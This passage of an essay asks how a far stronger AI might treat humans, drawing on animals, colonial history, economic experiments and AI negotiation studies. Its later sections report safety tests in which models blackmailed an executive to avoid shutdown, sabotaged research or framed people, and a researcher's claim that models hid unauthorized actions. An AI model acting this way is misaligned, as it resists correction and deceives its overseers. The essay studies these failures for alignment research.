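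An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle. Most of its ideas might be beyond us, but Grace points out that a useful deal needs very few shared ideas. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a great improvement for ants. It would help people too, as long as they had somewhere to go, which they would not if the AI wanted all the sunlight or heated the whole planet.

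Grace accepts that people are in a worse position than ants in one respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems will probably one day be able to do everything that people do. An AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with us. But AI could become very powerful before it can do everything that people do, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

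This concession limits what the argument can show. Humans get no net gain from trade with ants because a deal is impossible to arrange, although the ants' work would be worth paying for. A deal between people and a very advanced AI would be easy to arrange, but people's work might be worth almost nothing to the AI, in which case being able to communicate wouldn't help them.

### Gwern on animals that understand

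The writer Gwern replied that people can communicate with many animals and put them to work, and that some even understand payment and exchange, but people still don't trade with them. The trainer of the film dog Lassie may earn millions, but the dog gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. If wolves won't behave as people want, people breed them into dogs that will.

Gwern added that an animal's work may not cover the cost of keeping it. Chimpanzees learn quickly and can follow instructions, but in Gwern's view no service they can perform is worth the more than $20,000 a year it costs to keep one, and a chimpanzee may also attack its keeper.

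A dog owner answered that better communication would still lead to more trade. The owner's dog eats deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, and the owner would happily give it many treats to stop, but it cannot understand the offer. The example is a fair defence of Grace's claim that poor communication prevents some deals. However, Gwern's examples show that good communication is not enough, because someone who owns an animal and controls its breeding can get most of what it has to offer without giving it more than its keep.

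A beekeeper looks after honeybees in order to keep collecting from them, much like one of Olson's settled bandits. Californian almond growers pay the keeper around $200 a hive to have their trees pollinated. The keeper also takes honey, but leaves the bees enough food for the winter or replaces the honey with sugar syrup.

People do sometimes trade with free animals. In parts of Africa, a wild bird called the honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people use smoke and axes to get at the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. Each can signal to the other, and the bird can fly away if it gets nothing. But in many places where people can now buy sugar, they have stopped following honeyguides because they no longer need the birds' help, even though the birds can communicate as well as ever.

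Gwern also mentioned the Syrian wild ass, which people drove to extinction after finding that horses were better to ride. Horses replaced hybrids of the wild ass in the Middle East about 4,000 years ago, but the last known wild asses died in 1927, after heavy hunting, so the horse can't have been the whole cause. Once people had horses, though, they had less reason to protect the wild ass.

Species that are useful to people can become extremely numerous. By a 2018 estimate, the world's livestock weigh more than ten times as much as all its wild mammals. But their owners decide how they live and when they die. Rise for Animals, which campaigns against the use of animals in research, fears that AIs might one day farm people in the same way. An AI seems unlikely to farm people for their labor, because they eat a lot, grow slowly and would do less work than machines with the same resources. For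 the same reasons, if an AI doesn't care about people, extinction or neglect is more likely than farming.

### Elephants and bacteria

A large enough gap in scale might seem to keep two parties from having any dealings with each other. An elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium. It can't see bacteria, and they don't know that elephants exist. If a superintelligence were that far beyond people, perhaps each could get on with its own affairs.

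Elephants make no enzymes that can break down the walls of plant cells, according to *Comparison of the gut microbiome and resistome* (2023), and rely on gut microbes, including bacteria, to do it. The microbes ferment the plants into fatty acids, which the elephant absorbs for energy. Without the microbes, an elephant could starve no matter how much it ate. Calves are born without the microbes they need and have to get them from the dung of their mothers or other members of the herd.

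An elephant needs gut microbes to help digest its food, but it doesn't depend on particular ones. Metzler-Zebeli, Balfanz and Vollrath (2026), in *Fibrolytic capacity of the gut microbiome in captive African elephants (Loxodonta africana)*, studied the dung of five elephants at Vienna Zoo twice, a year apart. By the second sampling, the zoo had added carrots to the elephants' daily diet, and the microbes carried more genes for breaking down carrot pectin. The mix of microbes in each animal had also changed. With only five elephants and two samples, the study can't show exactly what the carrots did, but it suggests that one microbe can easily take another's place. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, an AI could depend completely on electricity but not on any one region that supplies it.

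Bacteria can also kill elephants. About 350 elephants died in Botswana in 2020. *Remote sensing and spatial analysis reveal unprecedented cyanobacteria bloom dynamics* (Lomeo, Tebbs and colleagues, 2024) compared where they died with satellite records of about 3,000 waterholes. Twenty waterholes near fresh carcasses had 123 blooms of cyanobacteria that year, up from 23 in the previous three years combined. Cyanobacteria can produce deadly toxins, and the researchers estimated that the elephants died within about 88 hours of drinking, after walking some 16 kilometres.

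Lomeo and colleagues wrote only that algal toxins could have contributed to the elephants' deaths, although King's College London reported that the analysis "all but confirms" toxic algae as the cause. The researchers' conclusion is safer, because satellites can detect a bloom but not poison in an elephant.

Another 35 elephants died in north-western Zimbabwe in the same year. *Pasteurella sp. associated with fatal septicaemia in six African elephants* (2023) reported a blood infection in six of the 15 animals sampled, and no evidence of toxins. *Genomic insights into the 2020 mass die-off event among African elephants* (Rasmussen, Roer and colleagues, 2025) reported that bacteria of the same type live harmlessly in the mouths of lions and leopards, but that the strain from the dead elephants had an unusual combination of toxins and surface molecules. Related bacteria killed more than 200,000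 saiga antelopes in Kazakhstan in May 2015.

So a weak party can be useful or dangerous even to a much larger one. But neither gets bacteria better treatment from elephants. An elephant can't find out what bacteria would accept in return for sparing it, and they couldn't keep a promise anyway. The ability to do harm wins concessions only if the other side knows how to avoid the harm. People could tell an AI what they wanted, so they would at least have a chance to use their ability to harm it in bargaining.

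### Cleaner fish and their clients

Some small animals depend on the restraint of much bigger ones and mostly get it. Cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of other fish, including predators that could swallow the cleaners. *Gene losses, parallel evolution and heightened expression confer adaptations* (2023) counts 208 species of fish and 51 of shrimp that clean other animals, and notes that they are usually smaller than the animals they clean.

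On an average day, the most common cleaner fish in the Indian and Pacific Oceans inspects 2,297 clients and eats 1,218 parasites, according to *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus* (2011). Some clients come back as many as 144 times in a day. The cleaner gets food and protection from predators. Biologists have disagreed about how much the clients gain, but experiments have shown that cleaners affect the number of fish and species on a reef.

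A predatory fish that swallowed its cleaner would get one small meal and then have to look for another cleaner, because it has no other good way to remove its parasites. Sparing the cleaner makes sense for the same reason that Thompson's AI taxes people instead of looting them, and the predator has no machines that could replace the cleaner.

The cleaner can cheat too, by biting off the client's protective mucus instead of a parasite. Clients that can reach several cleaning stations usually swim away, as *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (2026) explains, while those with only one station nearby usually chase the cleaner. The client's size matters less here than whether it has somewhere else to go, which fits Emerson's account of power.

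None of these fish can negotiate. Natural selection has given both sides habits that make the exchange work, so animals don't always need to communicate as much as Grace's argument suggests. But those habits took many generations to evolve. People and AIs have no such shared history, and developers replace their models every few months.

### Mitochondria, and a cell that lost its own

The most lasting partnership between very unequal parties is between complex cells, including our own, and their mitochondria. Mitochondria supply most of these cells' energy and are descended from free-living bacteria. Mohseni discusses them as an objection to the view that mutualism fails when power is unequal, since they have survived for more than a billion years inside far larger hosts.

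Mitochondria have survived under the host's control. Most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, so they now need proteins that only the host can make, and they can't leave or reproduce on their own. Mohseni compares this to domestication, and argues that people would be the domesticated partner in a similar relationship with AI. People who hope to remain partners with AI presumably want more independence than that.

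Control by the host also doesn't protect a partner that the host can do without. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, has no mitochondria. This is unusual, as *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains. Many microbes that live with little oxygen have shrunken mitochondria, some of which no longer produce energy, but the cells still need them for other jobs, especially assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need to work.

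*Monocercomonoides* acquired genes for this job from bacteria. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* (2018) concludes that it probably did so before it lost its mitochondria, since its closest relative has both the genes and a shrunken mitochondrion. Similarly, American farmers bought tractors before they gave up their horses.

In 2018 *Monocercomonoides* was still the only organism known to have lost its mitochondria completely in this way. This is mildly encouraging for people because it suggests that one essential job can protect a weak partner for a very long time. But a cell gets a substitute only by a lucky accident, whereas companies are already looking for substitutes for human workers, and an AI could look for them too.

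### How people drive other species to extinction

If an AI treated people as people have treated other species, the danger would depend on how much of the harm people do to those species is deliberate. In 2019 the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, ranked the main causes of damage to nature over the previous 50 years. On land and in fresh water, the largest cause was change in land use, mainly clearing for farming, followed by hunting, logging and other harvesting. In the sea the order was reversed, with fishing the largest cause.

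Clearing a forest to grow soybeans harms the animals living there as a by-product. Fishermen kill fish deliberately, but even people who kill for gain often destroy more than they intend. Fishermen don't want to overfish a species to extinction, for example, because that would leave them worse off.

Invasive species are another large cause. IPBES reported in 2023 that they had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and had been the only cause of 16 per cent. Rats from ships ate the eggs of birds that had never met a predator like them, though nobody on board meant the birds to die. Most of the harm people do to other species is therefore a by-product of something else, which supports Hawking's anthill analogy.

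People have also set out to exterminate animals that they considered a threat. The government of Tasmania paid more than 2,000 bounties on the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, between 1888 and 1909, because farmers blamed it for killing sheep. They probably blamed it for more sheep than it killed. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. (Disease and the loss of its habitat may also have contributed.)

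Being friendly does not always help the weaker party. The Falkland Islands wolf was so tame that gauchos, South American herdsmen, could hold out a piece of meat in one hand and stab the wolf with the other. Fur traders killed many of the wolves, and sheep farmers poisoned most of the rest. Charles Darwin, who saw the animal in the 1830s, predicted that it would soon be extinct, and it was gone by 1876.

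Doctors had a better reason to eradicate smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. People couldn't negotiate with the virus, so they wiped it out once they had the means. The last natural case was in 1977, and two laboratories still keep samples in case they are useful for research. Soares fears that an AI would likewise see people as a threat to remove, because they could build a rival to it.

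These cases are few, but that doesn't show that people have been restrained. They have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, locusts and mosquitoes and have failed. A more capable party might succeed quickly.

The strong can also be wrong about whether they need the weak. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. But sparrows also eat insects, and with fewer sparrows, insects damaged the crops. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests. China could correct its mistake because some sparrows were left. An AI that wrongly thought it could do without people might discover its mistake too late to help either side.

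### Where the comparison with AI fails

People differ from ants, elephants and wolves in several ways that could affect how an AI treats them:

- People build the AI. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, notes that ants and humans both evolved, whereas AI is "of our own creation", and that ants never had the ability to shape people.
- People train the AI, largely on human writing. Rise for Animals warns that it may learn from this that intelligence gives the strong a right to use the weak. It will also find many arguments against that idea, including those of Rise for Animals.
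- The AI did not evolve. A biologist suggested to Hawking that species compete because selection has favoured those that reproduce most, and that an AI might have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that an AI could have any goals, but thought it would probably still seek resources in order to achieve them.
- People and the AI can speak to each other, so they can make offers and promises. The AI can also use speech to threaten or deceive people, which nobody can do to an ant.
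- People own the chips, power stations and land that the AI uses. Ants have never owned anything that people depended on.

Ownership helps people only while they can enforce it or the AI respects it. If they know what to ask for, influencing how the AI develops could help them for much longer, because an AI that cared about people might continue to do so after it no longer needed them.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had shaped human beings to serve them. In one of his stories, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those tasks. The people never study disease, so they can do nothing when an epidemic destroys the colonies.

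In another story, the ants have made people enjoy killing anteaters that threaten a colony. The people set up vast anteater farms, release the animals beside anthills and kill them at the last moment. Some ants get eaten, but the people get more satisfaction than before. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them, because they have no concept of a farm.

Other stories give people more freedom but have different drawbacks. In one, people may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its nest but can't develop a medicine against the fungus. In another, people must protect the anthill exactly as it is. They go on to fill other planets with laboratories for its defence, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.

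Conitzer assumes in all of these stories that the ants' instructions work. But the ants can't foresee most of what people can do, so no instruction they could give is satisfactory. The stories are thought experiments and can't show that every attempt would fail. The ants in the later stories also do better than real ants, even if they miss many of the benefits people could have given them.

The gap between people and AI may also be narrower than the gap between ants and people. Conitzer considers an AI that understands every subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could still follow its reasons, with a lot of effort and help, and have a useful say in its decisions. He doubts that AI would stop there, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. But even an AI with a much smaller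 lead over us could be dangerous if it were faster than people, or far better at something like engineering diseases.

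## What people and AI agents do when their strength is unequal

People can make treaties and contracts and animals can't, so history and laboratory experiments with people are better evidence than studies of ants on how a strong party treats a weak one that can negotiate. Researchers have also begun to have AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, and to test whether an AI that learns to behave well in one situation also does so in others.

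### The fur trade around the Great Lakes

European hatters made their best felt from beaver fur, but by the seventeenth century western Europe had few beavers left, so French traders went to the Great Lakes to buy pelts. Native men did the trapping and Native women prepared the skins. For a long time the most valuable pelts were those people had worn as robes for a year or more, because wear removed the coarse outer hairs. French soldiers could have seized a canoe-load of furs but could not have forced anyone to hunt the next winter.

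France also needed allies. In the 1750s it had roughly 60,000 settlers in Canada, while the British colonies to the south had well over a million. Odawa, Ojibwe, Potawatomi and other warriors offset much of this disadvantage.

In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White argued that neither the French nor their Native allies could force the other to obey, so each learned to justify its demands by the other's customs. The allies called the French governor "father", which to them meant someone who gave presents and settled quarrels, and French governors had to do both. Killings strained the arrangement most. French law demanded the killer's death, whereas the allies usually accepted presents or a captive in place of the dead person. After some Native men killed two French traders near Lake Superior, the French officer Daniel Duluth had two of the killers executed in 1684 and then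 tried to console their people with a feast and presents, a combination that neither side's customs called for.

French dependence on Native allies did not protect every Native people. France could do without the Meskwaki, who lived west of Lake Michigan, fought France's other allies and got in the way of its trade. In 1730 French troops and their allies trapped a large group of Meskwaki on the Illinois prairie and killed several hundred, many of them women and children.

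Britain took over Canada in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, regarded presents to Native peoples as bribes and thought they were unnecessary with the French gone, so he cut them, along with supplies of gunpowder. In 1763 Native forces captured eight British forts in what became known as Pontiac's War. Hume had implied that colonised peoples could make their resentment felt, as these forces did. Britain recalled Amherst and brought back the presents. A royal proclamation, which officials had begun drafting before the war, forbade settlers to move west of the Appalachians.

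The war also shows the risk of relying on the power to do damage. While Native forces surrounded Fort Pitt, its officers gave two Delaware envoys blankets from the smallpox hospital, and Amherst recommended the same method in his letters. The attacks won concessions from the British government, but they also made some British officers want to exterminate the attackers.

### When settlers wanted the land

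Fur traders needed the people who lived on the land. After American independence, the settlers who crossed the Appalachians were mostly farmers, who wanted the land without those people.

At first the Native nations could resist. In 1791 a confederacy of them killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning. The United States offered to negotiate, but it also raised a larger army, which defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794. When warriors fled to a nearby British fort, the British kept the gates shut. The next year the confederacy gave up most of what is now Ohio. Ohio had about 45,000 people in the 1800 census and more than 580,000 in the 1820 census.

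Trade did not stop this, and in some places it contributed to it. In 1803 Thomas Jefferson privately recommended letting Native leaders run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay the debts. By that time many Native people depended on guns, cloth and metal tools that they could not make. In Emerson's terms, the Americans gained power because they had come to depend less on Native people, and because Native people had come to depend more on them.

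The British stopped supporting their Native allies after the War of 1812. By the mid-1840s the United States had moved most of the Native people of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois west of the Mississippi. In 1838 militiamen marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and more than 40 died on the way.

The change in what the newcomers wanted may not explain all of this, because the United States was also much stronger than New France had been. Events farther north help separate the two causes. Much of the land there was too cold or rocky for farming, and the Hudson's Bay Company kept buying furs from Cree and Ojibwe hunters long after the removals in the United States, although British power had grown as well. The hunters got better terms when companies competed for their furs. After the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main rival in 1821, it closed trading posts and spent less on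 presents.

### Why India leaves the Sentinelese alone

Perhaps 50 to 200 people live on North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal that belongs to India. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, and they shoot at most people who land. India could easily occupy the island, but it forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and the government did not punish any islanders for the killings.

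The Sentinelese can deter trespassers with arrows, but not a navy. They are safer because they have so little that India wants. Their island covers about 60 square kilometres, with dense forest and a reef that makes landing difficult, and nobody has found anything there worth mining. The Sentinelese resemble the African villages that were too poor to be worth a caravan's journey.

India holds back partly out of care for the Sentinelese. When Britain founded a colony in the same archipelago in 1858, several thousand other islanders lived there. About 50 of their descendants are left, largely because of disease. In 1880 a British officer carried six Sentinelese off to the colony. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents. Indian anthropologists later spent years bringing coconuts to the island, and in 1991 the islanders came out to take them by hand. The government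 ended these visits a few years later, partly for fear of infecting the islanders.

India gives up almost nothing by this policy, so the Sentinelese case doesn't show how much care it would take to protect people whose land was valuable. The Shompen may be a better test. A few hundred of them live on Great Nicobar, a much larger island in the same Indian territory, and the same law protects them. But Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and in 2022 the government approved a plan to build a container port, an airport, a power station and a town there for about $9 billion. The government says the project will not displace the Shompen. Anthropologists and other critics fear that newcomers will bring disease and that builders will clear forest the Shompen need.

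### Experiments with unequal partners

On the Great Lakes, need, strength and competition all changed within a few decades. An experimenter can change one at a time.

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied a game in which players receive an income each round and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by a number that represents the player's productivity, and divides the fund equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better in any one round by contributing nothing. People can still cooperate if they play repeatedly, because anyone who holds back may lose the others' contributions later.

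Suppose there are two players with a productivity of 1.6. A token in the fund becomes 1.6 tokens, and each player gets 0.8. The contributor loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. Let the rich player's income be e₁, the poor player's e₂, and the chance of another round δ. By holding back, the rich player saves 0.2e₁ in every round, but gives up 0.8e₂ in every later round if the poor player then stops contributing for good. Full cooperation can last only if

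0.8δe₂ ≥ 0.2e₁

If another round is almost certain, full cooperation is possible as long as the rich player has no more than about four times the poor player's income. Beyond that, the poor player has too little to withhold. Hauser and colleagues prove more generally that full cooperation is impossible if one player has too large a share of the income.

Productivity changes the limit. The following figures come from applying their condition to the productivities in their experiment, with another round almost certain:

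| | Rich player's loss per token contributed | Rich player's gain per token from the poor player | Highest ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a productivity of 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Rich player 1.9, poor player 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 13 |
| Rich player 1.3, poor player 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 2.7 |

Players keep cooperating across a wider wealth gap when the richer player is also more productive, because that player gets back nearly all of each token they contribute.

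To test this, the researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In the unequal pairs, one player had three times the other's income. When the richer player was also more productive, the pairs contributed much more than when the richer player was less productive, and they earned the largest surplus of any of the five groups. Most rich players in these pairs matched the share of income that their partners gave, although that meant giving three times as many tokens. When the richer player was less productive, many rich players matched only the number of tokens their partners gave.

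This is encouraging for people, since an AI richer than them would probably be more productive too. But even the most favourable limit in the table is 13 to 1. The game's rules also guarantee the poor player half of the fund, and they prevent the rich player from seizing the poor player's income or replacing them with a machine. A strong party free of any one of these rules would have less reason to cooperate.

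### Unequal power to punish

In the income experiment, the rich player could contribute more but had no special power to harm. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) varied the power to harm in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*. They had 120 people in London play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each does better by cheating. Cooperating took 2 units from a player and gave the partner 3. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from the partner, and a strong player's took 4. Players could also sit out a round, so that the strong could not simply bully the weak into cooperating.

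| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Punished a cheat after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |

Strong and weak players both cooperated most with a strong partner, but the differences were small. Strong players still cooperated with weak ones in more than three-quarters of the rounds they played together. They had a reason to, because although they could do more harm, they were no less dependent on a partner's cooperation, which was worth 3 units to them whether the partner was weak or strong.

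Punishment achieved little. Players who had cheated were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them as well did not make this more likely. Weak players who had been punished for cheating retaliated in about a fifth of the cases where their partner then cooperated, though there were few such cases. The researchers had expected weak players to accept punishment from strong ones quietly.

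A 2016 follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, let players choose how much to cooperate. Strong players again punished more often than weak ones, and they singled out weak partners. Weak players punished less when their partner was strong. Strong players could therefore cheat with less risk of punishment, but they still needed the weak player's contribution.

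### Giving and taking when the other side is powerless

In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money and lets them decide how much to give the weak player, an anonymous stranger who has to accept the decision. An indifferent dictator would keep everything. In a 2011 review of more than 600 versions of the game, the economist Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away 28 per cent on average, and that about a third gave nothing.

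Dictators' generosity depends on the options they have. In an experiment that the economist John List published in 2007, both people received $5 and the dictator received another $5 to divide. Of the dictators who could only give, 71 per cent gave something. When List also let them take up to $1 from the other person, 35 per cent gave. When they could take up to $5, only 10 per cent gave, and many took money. In a version where both people had earned their money by working, most dictators neither gave nor took.

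Some dictators in the first version may have given money to avoid looking mean, since giving nothing was the meanest choice available. Once they could take money, keeping their own $5 looked decent by comparison. An AI that is generous when it can only give might also behave differently if it could take.

But a dictator who takes money in this game may still care about the other person. Each dollar he takes makes the other person a dollar poorer. Suppose he values a stranger's dollar at 90 cents of his own. He cares a good deal about the stranger, but he still gains 10 cents on every dollar he takes, so he takes as much as he can, just as an indifferent dictator would.

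An experiment can detect slight care only if helping requires only a small sacrifice. In 2002 the economists James Andreoni and John Miller published an experiment that varied how much the other person gained from each unit the dictator gave up. Nearly a quarter of their subjects kept everything in every version, even when the other person would have received three times as much as they gave up. Christiano's argument concerns sacrifices of a billionth or less, so even these subjects might have cared enough to make them.

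### When AI agents bargain

Companies and shoppers have begun to let AI agents buy and sell for them, and some agents are much better at it than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The seller knew the wholesale price, the buyer had a budget, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

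The researchers measured the effect of unequal ability by comparing deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker models. Weak sellers accepted prices 9.5 per cent lower on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, accepted 14 per cent less. Weak buyers paid about 2 per cent more. A seller's profit falls by a larger proportion than the price. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 9.5 per cent lower cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

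Some weak agents overspent as well as bargaining badly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget as a buyer in nearly 12 per cent of all cases. Several models revealed their budget to the seller, although their instructions discouraged it. Sellers then raised the price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the shop price. Buyers with more money also bargained less hard. Across all the models, buyers with the largest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets did.

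Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's own belongings rather than haggle over imaginary sales. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then traded on an office message board with no human help. In the market whose deals the company carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including sales of a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

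The company ran three more markets for comparison. In two of the four, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the better agent improved its owner's price by 12 or 13 per cent. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

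The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. The survey also showed employees their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the four. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

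This was a small trial among colleagues, who may have cared little about a few dollars. It still suggests that people who rely on an AI to negotiate for them might not know when they are losing. They could try to narrow the gap by using a stronger AI, but they would have to trust it to act in their interest.

### Ability, patience and leverage

A better negotiator does not necessarily get a larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. More capable models created more value between them, but how they divided it depended mainly on how patient they were instructed to be, which accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation. This supports Mohseni's decision to treat bargaining power separately from capability. A weak party that could wait might do well against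 a cleverer one in a hurry, although an AI could probably wait longer than people.

Models have also used their leverage poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) told some buyers and sellers that they had a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and told others the reverse. Most models ignored this information. Weak sellers still opened with very high prices, and the models made larger concessions when strong than when weak. OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer when it had the advantage.

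By contrast, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse as a buyer when it faced a monopoly. The buyers' weakness may have hurt them whether or not they understood it, since a seller without competitors can hold out for a high price. Both sets of experiments used models that are now well out of date, so it would be unwise to expect a newer AI to overlook its own strength.

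In all these experiments, the strong agent had to make a deal to get anything. It could not take the goods, and its client had the same legal rights as the other side. The experiments show that differences in ability affect the terms of trade between otherwise equal parties. They are not evidence that an AI would keep trading if it could do without the other side or rob it.

### Does trained care carry over?

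Whether a stronger AI would rob people depends on how much it cares about them. Developers try to train their models to behave well, but they can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over from training to new situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with staged temptations, described in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one, an AI working for an organisation learns that a man is about to shut it down, and finds emails about his affair that it could use to blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave in to such temptations 22 per cent of the time.

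The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice but was not itself tempted to do anything. This still almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, with only one twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on near-copies of the test. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit, which training on the near-copies had not done. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour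 rate was 19 per cent.

Training on documents about those values and on stories of AIs behaving well also cut the rate of blackmail in another experiment from 65 per cent to 19, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI finding that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in some subjects improves behaviour in others. They succeeded with one small OpenAI model but got much weaker results with other models. They attributed the weaker results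 partly to the quality of their training data.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what goes on inside models, gave a less hopeful summary in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carried over much better than other training, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

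### What tests on today's models leave open

An AI can resist the temptation to harm someone without caring about that person. In one sample answer that Kutasov and colleagues print, the retrained model decides against blackmail. It mentions the man's privacy, but most of its reasons concern integrity and respect for the organisation's right to shut it down. Those are good reasons for an AI under human control to behave well, but they might give people little protection from an AI that no longer recognised anyone as its overseer.

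Good behaviour could also depend on which character the model is playing. In one of the temptations, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the company's values, models gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. If a model cares about people only while playing one character, people would depend on it continuing to play that character.

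A model that resists temptation in all of 1,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate might be tolerable in a shop assistant, but not in an AI with many chances to seize power, since taking one of them would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a network to recognise forks. Most tests of AI behaviour are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design, whereas going from a chatbot to an AI that runs the world is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork lit from an unfamiliar angle.

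Today's models do not hold power over people. Their makers can retrain them or switch them off, so good behaviour is in a model's interest whether or not it cares about anyone. A French officer of the 1680s had similar reasons to be polite to his allies, and his politeness did not show what Europeans would do once they no longer needed them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

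Developers could improve their tests by drawing on List's experiment and giving models real chances to take things as well as to help, including when taking would benefit the models. They could start with small amounts of money or computing power and gradually increase them. But a model that knew developers could reverse the result would have a reason to behave, and if developers could not reverse it, this would no longer be a test.
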